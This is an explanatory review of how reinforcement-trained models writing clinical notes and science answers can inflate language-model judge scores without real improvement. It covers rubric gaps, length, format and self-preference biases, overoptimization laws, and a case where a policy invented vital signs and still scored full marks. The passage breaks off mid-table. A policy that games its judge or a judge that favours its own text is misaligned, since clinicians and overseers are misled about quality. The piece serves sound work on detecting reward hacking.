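# Telling better writing from judge-pleasing in reinforcement-trained medical and scientific text

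## What separates better writing from writing that pleases the judge?

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers often follow its general training with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, a scoring procedure assigns that text a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers now use this method for specialised writing such as clinical notes, answers to health questions and explanations of scientific problems, where the reward usually comes from a second language model that grades the text.

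The *policy* is the model that learns to write. The *base model* is the policy before this training, and a *checkpoint* is a saved state of the policy during it. The *judge* (some papers say verifier or grader) is the model that scores the writing, and the *training judge* is the one whose scores serve as the reward. When those scores rise, the policy may be writing notes that are more accurate, cover more of what matters and serve the clinician better, which is a *real gain*. The notes may also just have come to resemble what this judge scores highly, which is *judge-mimicry*. Most training runs probably contain some of each, and it is hard to tell how much.

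### One training step

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. At each step, the model writes three notes from one conversation. GPT-4o splits each note into factual claims and checks them against the conversation. This gives precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, and recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note covers. The reward is ten times the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high.

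Suppose the three notes earn 8.2, 7.6 and 7.0. The average is 7.6, so their differences from it are +0.6, 0 and −0.6. The software then changes the policy's parameters to make the first note more probable and the third less probable, and moves on to the next conversation. The update uses no reference note and no explanation of what was wrong with the third note.

This procedure is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with an extra model about as large as the policy, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward. The original version also divides each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation, and it penalizes the policy for drifting far from an earlier copy of itself.

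Because the group's average is subtracted from each score, only differences within a group matter. *RePO* (2025) points out that if every version gets the same reward, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. A judge that marks all notes half a point too high therefore does no damage, since subtracting the average removes the extra half point. But if the judge adds half a point only to notes with bullet points, the policy will learn to write bullet points.

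### Why the reward comes from a model

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a key. Clinical notes have no such key, because many different notes of the same visit are acceptable and a fluent one may be dangerous. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU count the words that a text shares with a human-written reference, so they treat "no known drug allergies" and "known drug allergies" as nearly identical. Jhaveri and colleagues note that these are poor measures of clinical accuracy and completeness, and that public collections of expert-written notes are small. Developers therefore use a *learned reward*, a number that a trained model computes when no fixed rule is adequate. Learned rewards take three common forms.

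One such judge is the preference-trained reward model. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises the process, people or other models compare outputs for the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that maximises the prediction. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that such models tend to rely on length, formatting quirks and the annotators' own biases, and that they need many comparisons. Expert comparisons of long clinical notes are scarce.

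A simpler method is to prompt a general-purpose language model for a rating from 1 to 10 and use that as the reward. This avoids training a reward model, but it doesn't define what a rating of 7 means.

The third form gives the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for the request at hand. Rubric rewards in medicine start with Gunjal and colleagues, although other groups were using checklists at about the same time, for instance to tune models on preferences. Physicians had already written rubrics for HealthBench, a test of 5,000 clinical conversations. Gunjal and colleagues turned the idea into a training signal. They had GPT-4o write a rubric for each of some 20,000 medical questions, working from a reference answer. The policy then produced 16 answers per question, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini marked them, and GRPO did the rest. In the plainest version of the reward, the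 judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and

reward = weights of the criteria met ÷ weights of all criteria.

In the version that worked best, the judge uses the whole rubric to give one overall rating. Training this way led to HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a bare 1-to-10 rating. Physicians wrote the test rubrics, but GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, also applied them in the test, so a habit that raised its ratings in training could raise the test scores too. In the parallel science experiment, the advantage was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. A judge's preferences in prose have little effect on those scores, but the test doesn't measure writing.

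### What a rise in the score is made of

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

True quality is how well the text does its job. Bias is whatever the judge adds or subtracts for other reasons, in a consistent direction. Noise is the scatter that appears when the same judge marks comparable texts slightly differently. Over a large test set the noise averages out, and if one compares the trained policy with the base model, what remains is

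change in score = change in quality + change in bias.

A change in score combines any change in quality with any change in the judge's bias, and the score alone cannot separate them. A rise of 0.10 could reflect a gain in quality of 0.10 with no change in bias, no gain in quality at all, or a loss of 0.05 hidden by a bias of 0.15. Marking more texts reduces only the noise, and testing on new texts does not solve the problem either. Jhaveri and colleagues report that their claim score rose from 0.73 to 0.78 on conversations that the policy had not seen in training. This rules out memorisation of the training material, but the same tool supplied the reward and measured the gain, so any systematic error in it would affect both. They therefore added a comparison by GPT-5, an *outside judge*, meaning one that had played no part in the training.

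The sum is a simplification because it assumes that quality has a single value on the judge's scale, which is doubtful for a text with several kinds of reader. But it gives *reward hacking* an exact meaning. Wang and colleagues define it as growth in the bias term during training while true quality stalls or falls. By this definition, a run in which quality rises by 0.02 and bias by 0.08 is not reward hacking, even though four fifths of the reported improvement comes from bias. Anyone measuring how much the writing has improved needs to account for such runs too.

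A discharge summary is the letter in which a hospital tells a patient's general practitioner (GP) what happened and what to do next. Suppose a patient came in with a chest infection and is allergic to penicillin, but the draft summary omits the allergy. One edit adds it. Another edit still omits it, but adds headings and changes "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia". If the judge gives the draft 6 and each edited version 7, and the three texts form one GRPO group, the average is 6.67. The update reinforces both edits equally because each scores 0.33 above the average, while the draft scores 0.67 below it.

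A GP would not value headings and a recorded allergy equally, even if the judge gives them the same score. In *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026) built a 12-item scoring instrument and weighted each item by how relevant experts in an earlier study had rated it and how closely they agreed. Allergies and intolerances carry 9.89% of the maximum score and layout 4.37%, so going from the worst rating to the best on layout adds less than half as much as it does on allergies. If the X-ray was unclear, a firmer diagnosis also makes the letter worse. The policy can use headings in every summary, whereas it must find an allergy in the record, and including it helps only with that patient. Over many training steps, the easier habit can spread and increase the effect of a small scoring error.

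### Three sources of false gain

The headings and the firm diagnosis illustrate one source of undeserved marks, which is resemblance to a style the judge favours. Wang and colleagues list long-windedness, flattery and self-praise among the features that earn such marks from language-model judges. These features can raise a score even when no criterion mentions them.

A judge may also credit a criterion that the text does not meet. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this verifier failure and sort the cases into three types. Suppose the rubric requires the summary to state the drug allergy and the reaction it caused. The judge may accept a summary that names penicillin but omits the reaction, treating half of a compound criterion as the whole. It may infer the allergy because the summary says the ward chose clarithromycin,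 an antibiotic that doctors often give to patients who cannot take penicillin, even though the summary never mentions an allergy. Or it may accept a general sentence about checking medicines for safety because the topic is right.

Finally, the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric may omit something important. If no criterion covers invented medication, a summary can list a drug that the patient never took and lose no points. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the model-written rubrics they used for training. Criteria that reward a text for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a statement or that forbid something. The imbalance was smaller but still large in HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, at 76.1% to 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues offer the plausible explanation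 that one can list the facts an answer should contain, but hardly all the ways it can mislead.

Low weights have a similar effect. One sample rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. One of its seven criteria is the recommended dose. With the weights they used for the plain version of the reward (1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, 0.9 for a pitfall avoided), an answer that names the wrong dose but meets the other six criteria still earns 4.3 of 5.3 points, or 81%. Adding pitfall criteria may not be enough either. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all of them, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that pitfalls written by a model are too general to penalise the errors that policies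 actually make.

For a rubric-based reward it is possible to write down where the false part enters. Let S be the score that the training judge gives, R the score that a faultless marker would give with the same rubric, and Q the true quality. Then

S − Q = (S − R) + (R − Q).

The first bracket, S − R, contains marking errors, including undeserved credit and any influence of style on the judge's verdicts. The second, R − Q, contains the rubric's failings. A more capable judge shrinks the first but can leave the second as large as before. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues have stronger judges re-mark the same answers with the same rubric, which helps estimate S − R. They also ask those judges which answer is better without showing them the rubric. This *rubric-free judging* helps estimate R − Q. Nobody observes R or Q directly, so the estimates are only as good as the stronger judges.

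### When style is part of quality

In clinical writing, some stylistic preferences reflect real quality and shouldn't be counted as bias. A GP interviewed for *General practitioners' continuation and acceptance of medication changes at sectorial transitions* described reading the first three lines of a discharge letter thoroughly, skimming the rest and then reading the conclusion. This reader could easily miss an allergy in the middle of a long paragraph, so a heading that makes it visible improves the letter. King and Barber (1991), in *Towards Better Discharge Summaries*, surveyed 99 GPs and found overwhelming support for short lists of problems in order of priority over conventional prose. An Austrian guideline, which *Design and preliminary evaluation of a newly designed patient-friendly discharge letter* reproduces, prescribes the sub-headings, including one for allergies and intolerances.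 General scales for clinical notes also cover presentation. The PDQI-9, which *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* applied to primary care notes, rates whether a note is organized, comprehensible and succinct as well as whether it is accurate and thorough.

A feature makes writing better if it helps the intended reader find, understand or correctly weigh something in the text. A heading does this when it marks the allergy but not when it sits over an empty phrase, and firm wording does it only where the findings justify it. So the second edit may have deserved part of the extra point it got for its headings, and stripping out all formatting before the judge sees the text is not enough alone to remove the bias from a score.

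It is hard even for clinicians to say how large the deserved part is. Five physicians used Bentheim and colleagues' instrument to rate 20 discharge summaries. Their agreement on structure and organization was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On language and clarity it was only 0.02. Nearly all the summaries scored well on language and clarity, which lowers alpha, and a second coefficient that is less sensitive to such clustering put the agreement at 0.88. The physicians agreed that the summaries were well written, but they ranked them in almost no consistent order, so their ratings are of little use for checking a judge's style marks.

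## What do judging models reward besides content?

Physicians' style ratings are too unreliable to check a judge against, so researchers mostly test the judge itself. They vary or measure one feature of a text and see whether the judge's score changes with it. A feature that raises the score can be mistaken for improvement only if training also makes it more common in the policy's writing.

Medical studies rarely test judging models for bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies in which a language model judged health-related output, and 36 of them reported no bias test. Three studies tested for bias from the order of presentation, two for self-preference, one for length bias and none for format bias. GPT models did the judging in 36 of the 49 studies, and 27 studies used no other model family. Only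 three studies used the judge's scores for training.

A second review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that 8 of 134 studies (6%) calibrated their judge. Calibration here includes swapping the order of two answers and testing whether the judge favours longer answers, more confident answers or answers it wrote itself. The first review found some bias test in 27% of studies. The two figures probably differ because the reviews counted different things, but in both reviews most studies did not test their judge for bias.

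### Length

The simplest test correlates a text's length with its score. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven models to 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of rare diseases. Three specialist physicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated the answers' accuracy from 1 to 5. They rated GPT-4's answers highest, so these became the reference answers. Six judging models then scored the other 150 answers against them.

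The rank correlation between length and score, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ordering, ranged from 0.025 for the GPT-4 judge to 0.162 for DeepSeek-R1-14B. It was 0.167 for the physicians, so no judging model's scores followed length more closely than theirs did.

This null result deserves weight because it comes from medical text and includes a comparison with experts. However, Zhao and colleagues call it exploratory because they did not vary length independently of other factors. If a weak model writes long answers, its errors lower the scores for long answers and can hide a bias toward length. The judges also had a reference answer, which many judges used in training lack. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose that a judge pass this kind of test if the correlation between length and score is below 0.2 on samples of controlled quality, so that length explains less than 4% of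 the variation in scores. They offer this threshold as a starting point that still needs validation in clinical tasks.

Other judges do respond to length, but in different directions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three of the four judges it examined, all except Skywork. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) asked two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which of two very short stories was better. Zephyr's fully trained judge favoured longer stories, while OLMo-2's favoured shorter ones. If the paper's length scale uses natural logarithms, doubling a story's length raised its chance of winning by about 12 percentage points with Zephyr's judge and lowered it by about 11 with OLMo-2's. Both preferences were weaker in the base models. But the longest stories had often hit a word limit and stopped mid-sentence, which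 a judge might reasonably dislike.

In 2024, the usual view was that judges liked long answers, and Dubois and colleagues had built a length-controlled score to compensate. Both trained judges did favour the longer story when asked which was "more creative", but a correction for length cannot simply be carried over from one judge to another, or even from one question to another.

### Formatting and confident tone

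Formatting is the least measured of these features. None of the 49 studies in the first review tested it. The "format" test that Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose checks whether the same text gets an equivalent mark on a different scoring scale, so a judge could pass it and still give an extra point for headings.

From the studies they reviewed, Li, Li and colleagues conclude that judges may reward fluent text despite factual errors, rate text as complete because it is clearly organised, and rate it as professionally credible because its tone is assertive. They give no overall estimate of how often this happens. Zhao and colleagues looked at cases in which their GPT-4 judge disagreed with the physicians. The judge gave high accuracy marks to some well-structured answers that were wrong about how a disease works or is inherited. It also penalised cautious or imperfect phrasing more heavily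 than the physicians did, even when the clinical message was acceptable.

The second error is worrying when the judge is used to train a policy, because a judge that marks down caution will reward changing "probable pneumonia" to "pneumonia", whatever the X-ray showed. The first error is harder to interpret. The structure may have raised the score, or the judge may have failed to identify the right answer, in which case an unstructured version would have scored just as well. Telling these apart requires comparing the judge's scores for two versions of the same answer that differ only in layout.

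### Order of presentation

A judge that compares two texts may favour one because it comes first or second. Researchers measure this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and checking how much its verdict changes. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked models which of two stories was more creative, the probability of choosing a given story shifted by 0.15 on average between the two orders for both base models. For the fully trained judges, the shift was 0.37 (OLMo-2) and 0.21 (Zephyr). These models are small and the task was judging fiction, but with only three medical studies on record, there is little to compare the results with.

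An evaluator can easily correct for the effect of order by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the scores, or by declaring a tie when the verdicts conflict. Order has no effect on a judge that scores one text at a time, as the judges in 42 of the 49 healthcare studies did. It matters when an evaluator compares the trained policy's text with the base model's and always puts the trained text in the same position.

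### Self-preference

When a judging model ranks its own text first, the text may be better, the judge may be biased, or both. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the ranking alone cannot show which. It also reports that several leading models favour their own answers even though they are good at telling good answers from bad ones, so skill at judging does not rule out this bias.

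Suppose models A and B each write a discharge summary, and each then scores both. Model A gives its own text 8.0 and B's text 7.0, a gap of 1.0. Model B gives A's text 7.4 and its own 7.2, a gap of 0.2. The contrast between the two judges is the difference between these gaps, 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. It stays the same if one judge scores every text higher by the same amount.

Now let *d* be the real lead of A's text, *a* the undeserved bonus that A gives its own text, and *b* the bonus that B gives its own. Then

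*d* + *a* = 1.0 and *d* − *b* = 0.2, so *a* + *b* = 0.8.

The two judges' scores give only two equations for three unknowns, which are A's bias (*a*), B's bias (*b*) and the true lead of A's text. That lead is 0.2 if the whole 0.8 is A's bias, and 1.0 if it is all B's. As long as neither judge marks its own work down, any value in between fits the scores equally well, so dividing the 0.8 requires a third reference. If a trustworthy outside rating puts the lead at 0.3, then *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.1. If it puts the lead at 0.9, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.7. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines its measure of self-preference similarly, as the judge's score for its own text minus a "gold" judgment of that text.

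In the rare-disease study, the physicians can serve as the third reference. The Gemma 3 judge scored the answers of Gemma 2, an older relative, 3.80 on average, 0.85 above the physicians' 2.95. It also overrated the other five models by 0.57 on average, which leaves a possible family bonus of 0.28. The same subtraction leaves 0.27 for the Llama judge, 0.10 for DeepSeek and roughly nothing for Qwen. With only 25 answers per model, differences of this size could be chance. Zhao and colleagues likewise interpret the pattern as general leniency. Their design could not show whether GPT-4 favours itself, because GPT-4's answers were the reference.

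Rubrics may reduce self-preference, since the judge only has to decide whether each criterion is met. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 models that each marked answers from all 12. On HealthBench, a medical test with physician-written rubrics, they compared each judge with the majority verdict of a panel of five large judges from different families. They measured how often a judge passed a text on criteria that the panel said it failed. They then divided the judge's rate for its own text by its rate for text from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. They also measured how many points, out of 100, a judge added to its own overall score relative to the panel, after removing the judge's general leniency.

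| Judge | Wrongly passed criteria, own text ÷ unrelated text | Points added to its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | −0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.00 | −1.1 |

According to the ratio, six of the 12 judges favoured themselves by more than sampling error would explain, four were harder on themselves than on others, and two showed no clear difference. The two measures can disagree, as they do for Claude Sonnet, because the ratio ignores criteria that a judge wrongly marks as failed.

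Self-preference doesn't account for all of the table's largest figure, Gemma 3 4B's 10.9 points, because both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated Gemma, by 3.2 to 4.9 points. GPT-5's bonus is harder to explain this way, since nine of the 11 other judges scored GPT-5 lower than the panel did. But the panel also consists of models, and GPT-5 may sometimes be right where they are wrong, so its measured self-preference may be too large. For judges that sit on the panel, the measured self-preference is probably too small.

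This doubt disappears when a program can check the answer. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark scored by unit tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark its own failing code as passing as it was to do so for failing code from unrelated models. The ratio makes the effect sound larger than it is, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts and its error rate on other models' code was probably very low. Grouping the problems by difficulty reduced the ratio to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and to zero in the easiest.

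Self-preference was stronger when judges compared two texts directly than when they used a rubric. In HealthBench, it was stronger on criteria that penalise faults and on criteria about communication or emergency referral, and weaker on criteria about following instructions. A majority vote of several judges reduced the bias without removing it.

Some of what earlier work called self-preference is probably just poor judging. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability the judge gave its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with an equally inferior one from another model, measured again, and counted as self-preference only the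 extra probability the judge had given its own answer.

On a test of general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own inferior answers a 39% chance of winning, only 7 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference varied by judge and task. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23 points on a multiple-choice knowledge test, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, judging news summaries, gave the substitutes a chance of winning 18 to 23 points higher than their own summaries. The tests included no medical writing, most of the judges were older models, and in the open-ended tasks other language models decided which answer was inferior.

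In reinforcement training, an undeserved mark raises the reward whether it comes from self-preference or from incompetence, so this result tells us more about the cause of the error than about the harm it does. Self-preference creates a false appearance of progress only if it grows during training, for instance because the policy's text becomes more like the judge's. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they leave testing this to future work.

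### Text that the judge finds predictable

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. The negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually follows is called that token's surprisal, so less probable tokens have higher surprisal. *Perplexity* is calculated by averaging surprisal over all the tokens in a text and then undoing the logarithm. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Text has low perplexity when that particular model predicts it well.

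Panickssery and colleagues showed that judging models favour their own writing. This may be because judges reward predictable text, and a model's own text is usually predictable to it. That looked like a good explanation in 2024, when Wataoka and colleagues found that judges score predictable text higher than human raters do, whoever wrote it. More recent evidence supports it less well. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was associated with the length of the output and the judge's ability to recognise its own text, and less so with perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to a model.

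Training might also narrow both what a model writes and what it prefers as a judge, so that it comes to reward the predictable prose that models like it have learned to produce. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following OLMo-2 and Zephyr through post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Both families learn first from example answers and then from pairs of better and worse answers. OLMo-2 finishes with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. At every stage, each model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. It also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, and the researchers estimated how strongly its choices were associated with predictability when length was held constant.

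The trained stages wrote more predictable stories. Measured with the other family's base model, surprisal per token was 7 to 9% lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% lower for Zephyr, where perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9 after the first stage. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point in the main estimate. That estimate is imprecise because it rests on ten prompts, and the data are compatible with growth of up to about 5 points on the most unequal pairs, or 2.7 on an average pair.

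Even a judge's constant preference can distort scores, because the writing changes during training. OLMo-2's base judge slightly favored predictable stories. Based on its estimated slope, a drop in surprise as large as Zephyr's would raise a story's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points. This estimate is rough because each pair compared stories from different training stages, and the judge may have been responding to something else that changed between stages. No judge read stories from its own model family, so the experiment also did not test for self-preference.

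The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When asked which text was "more creative", no trained judge reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. When asked which was "better", every judge preferred the intact story in at least 88% of pairs. Rubric criteria such as "clear" or "professional" probably need the same check before use.

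Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried and failed to produce pairs of stories that differed in predictability but not in quality. Making the model choose its words more randomly gave less predictable stories, but some contradicted themselves. When they read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six, so a judge with the same preference may be right. Predictability and quality are probably even harder to separate in clinical notes, because standard wording makes a note predictable and also helps the next clinician read it.

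## How does training enlarge a small judging error?

A judge can be a poor reward even if experts who check its marks on the base model's notes find almost nothing wrong. Training makes high-scoring notes more common, so if the judge overrates a kind of note that was too rare to appear in the check, that kind can come to fill the policy's output. How common it becomes depends on how much the judge overrates it, how rare it was at first, and how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score.

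### What reward training aims at

Reward training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the base model writes text *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the trained policy writes it with probability *q*(*x*), the KL divergence is the average of log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)) over the texts that the trained policy writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. With *r*(*x*) for the judge's score, training looks for the policy *q* that maximises

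average of *r* under *q* − (1/β) × KL(*q*, *p*).

The number β sets the pressure. A large β makes the penalty small and lets the policy move further.

To solve this, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, define a candidate policy

*q\**(*x*) = *p*(*x*) e^(β*r*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*x*) = (1/β)(log *q\**(*x*) − log *p*(*x*) + log *Z*). When this replaces *r* in the quantity to be maximised, the terms in log *p* cancel and leave

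(1/β) log *Z* − (1/β) × KL(*q*, *q\**).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when *q* equals *q\**, so *q\** is the best policy. Each text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), which is called the exponential tilt. As in GRPO, only differences between scores matter, because dividing by *Z* cancels any constant added to all of them.

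Suppose the policy can write only two notes for a visit, a sound one with probability 98% and one containing an invented finding with probability 2%. The judge scores the second note 1 point higher. At β = 4, that extra point multiplies the bad note's weight by e⁴, or about 54.6, raising it from 0.02 to 1.09, while the sound note's weight stays at 0.98. The bad note's probability becomes 1.09 ÷ (1.09 + 0.98), or about 53%. It would be 13% at β = 2 and 98% at β = 8.

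Before training, this error raised the average score by only 0.02 points, and an expert who read eight of the base model's notes had an 85% chance of seeing no bad ones. Rarity offers little protection because the formula multiplies by a note's initial frequency, whereas the judge's error is in the exponent. At β = 4, a type of note that is ten times as rare reaches about the same share if the judge overrates it by another 0.58 points. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and may not reach *q\**, so the formula predicts whether a type of note will become more common more reliably than it predicts by how much.

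### Why quality can rise before it falls

The two-note case leaves out the good that the same training can do. Suppose the base model writes a thin but correct note 78% of the time, a complete and correct one 20% of the time, and a complete-looking one with invented findings 2% of the time. Experts would give these notes 0, 1 and −1 points, and the judge gives them 0, 1 and 2. The judge therefore agrees exactly with the experts on 98% of the base model's notes, and across all of them the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.57. The tilt formula then gives:

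| β | Complete and correct | Invented findings | Judge's average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 20% | 2% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 37% | 10% | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 44% | 33% | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 15% | 84% | 1.83 | −0.68 |

At low pressure the policy really improves, because most of what the judge rewards is worth having. As the pressure β grows, the experts' average score changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, taken over the notes the policy writes at that pressure. A validation study on base-model notes estimates this covariance at β = 0, where it is positive. In the example it turns negative just above β = 1, and a study of the base model's notes alone would miss this change unless it included enough of the rare notes.

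Researchers knew the pattern before language models graded clinical notes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying for human comparisons by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the smaller models. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell as a policy moved away from its starting point. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from that point, the large model's score under reinforcement learning closely followed

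gain = *d* × (*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. By this formula the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked. Larger training judges had a smaller *b*, which delays the fall and raises the peak. The drift penalty did not give better quality at a given distance. It worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

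Some judging errors never make quality fall. If a judge's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any rise in the score is a real gain, so quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may tend to be better among ordinary answers, and the reward model then also favors very long answers, for which the pattern no longer holds. Their experiment treats the large model's judgments as the truth, so it leaves out that model's own errors about what people want.

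*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), where the policy learns from pairs of better and worse texts without a separate reward model. The same formula fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the earlier study's large reward model. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

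Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much a policy can gain from a given amount of preference data. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and trained judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. With *M* comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of *K*, the attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. When data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Letting the KL divergence go much beyond log *M* brings no further gain and risks a loss. The law does not directly apply to a judge that works from a prompt and a rubric, because such a judge has no *M*.

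### Which notes should experts label?

Before training, developers who use a rubric judge can have experts mark a few notes, then revise the rubric where the judge and experts disagree. This check can fail if the notes come from the base model, which is the obvious source. In the two-note example, there is an 85% chance that none of eight base-model notes would contain the invented finding. The judge's error would then go uncorrected, and training would enlarge it.

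Dandapanthula and colleagues first train the base model against the unrevised judge as a trial run, which makes the overrated notes common (53% in the example). They then take notes for labelling from this trial model. But if the judge underrates a kind of good note, the trial model will have nearly stopped writing it, so a sample of its notes will not reveal the error. The researchers therefore calculate, for every possible text, the highest probability that training could give it under any reward reasonably close to the judge's. These probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are the *envelope distribution*.

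"Reasonably close" has two parts. Over the trial model's texts, the difference between the reward and the judge's score may have a variance of at most *M*² (this *M* is a size of error, not a number of comparisons). The difference may also vary by at most *S* between any two texts. For a text that the trial model writes with probability *s*, the highest attainable probability is then

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) e^(−βσ)), where σ is the smaller of *M*/√(*s*(1 − *s*)) and *S*.

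With two notes and strong pressure, this is close to 1 for both notes, so a draw from the envelope gives each one about half the time. Eight draws would then miss the bad note only 0.4% of the time. For full-length notes, a computer can sample the envelope by drawing notes from the trial model and discarding some of the most probable ones.

The policy's loss from training on the revised judge instead of on true quality is at most the product of β/2, a coverage factor, and the variance of the revised judge's remaining error on the kind of notes that experts labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a text's probability after training to its probability in the labelled sample. If training could raise the bad note's probability to nearly 100%, the factor would be about 50 (1 ÷ 0.02) for labels from the base model and about 2 for an even split. The mathematical case for the envelope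 is that it minimizes the worst-case value of this factor.

The bound assumes that training reaches the exact tilt, and that both true quality and the revised judge lie within the limits *M* and *S* of the original judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that the second assumption is usually impossible to verify. It is most likely to fail when the judge has a large, unsuspected error.

### The invented vital signs

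They tried the method on clinical notes. The policy, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from the doctor-patient conversations in ACI-Bench, a public dataset. It was instructed to include only what someone had said in the visit, under headings that included vital signs. The training judge, Qwen3-8B, used a completeness rubric that gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of nine elements of the note, including "Vital signs documented".

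In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The trial model's note nevertheless listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, and values for breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. The judge gave the note 18 points out of 18.

The stand-in for true quality was a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, not a panel of physicians. It rated each note from 0 to 1 and counted invented numerical vital signs. It gave this note 0.5.

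For each version of the judge, Terra labelled eight notes, one from each of eight conversations, and a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the rubric to repair the disagreements it found. The revised judge then ranked 16 base-model notes for each of 16 conversations, and DPO trained the policy on the resulting pairs. The experiment did not use GRPO, in which the policy keeps producing new notes and could start making errors that no note in a fixed pool contains. Dandapanthula and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times and tested each policy on 16 other conversations, which gave 192 notes per result after training and 64 for the untrained model. Each cell in the table gives two results, the first with labels from the base model and the second with labels from the envelope.

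| Training updates | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality (Terra) | Original judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
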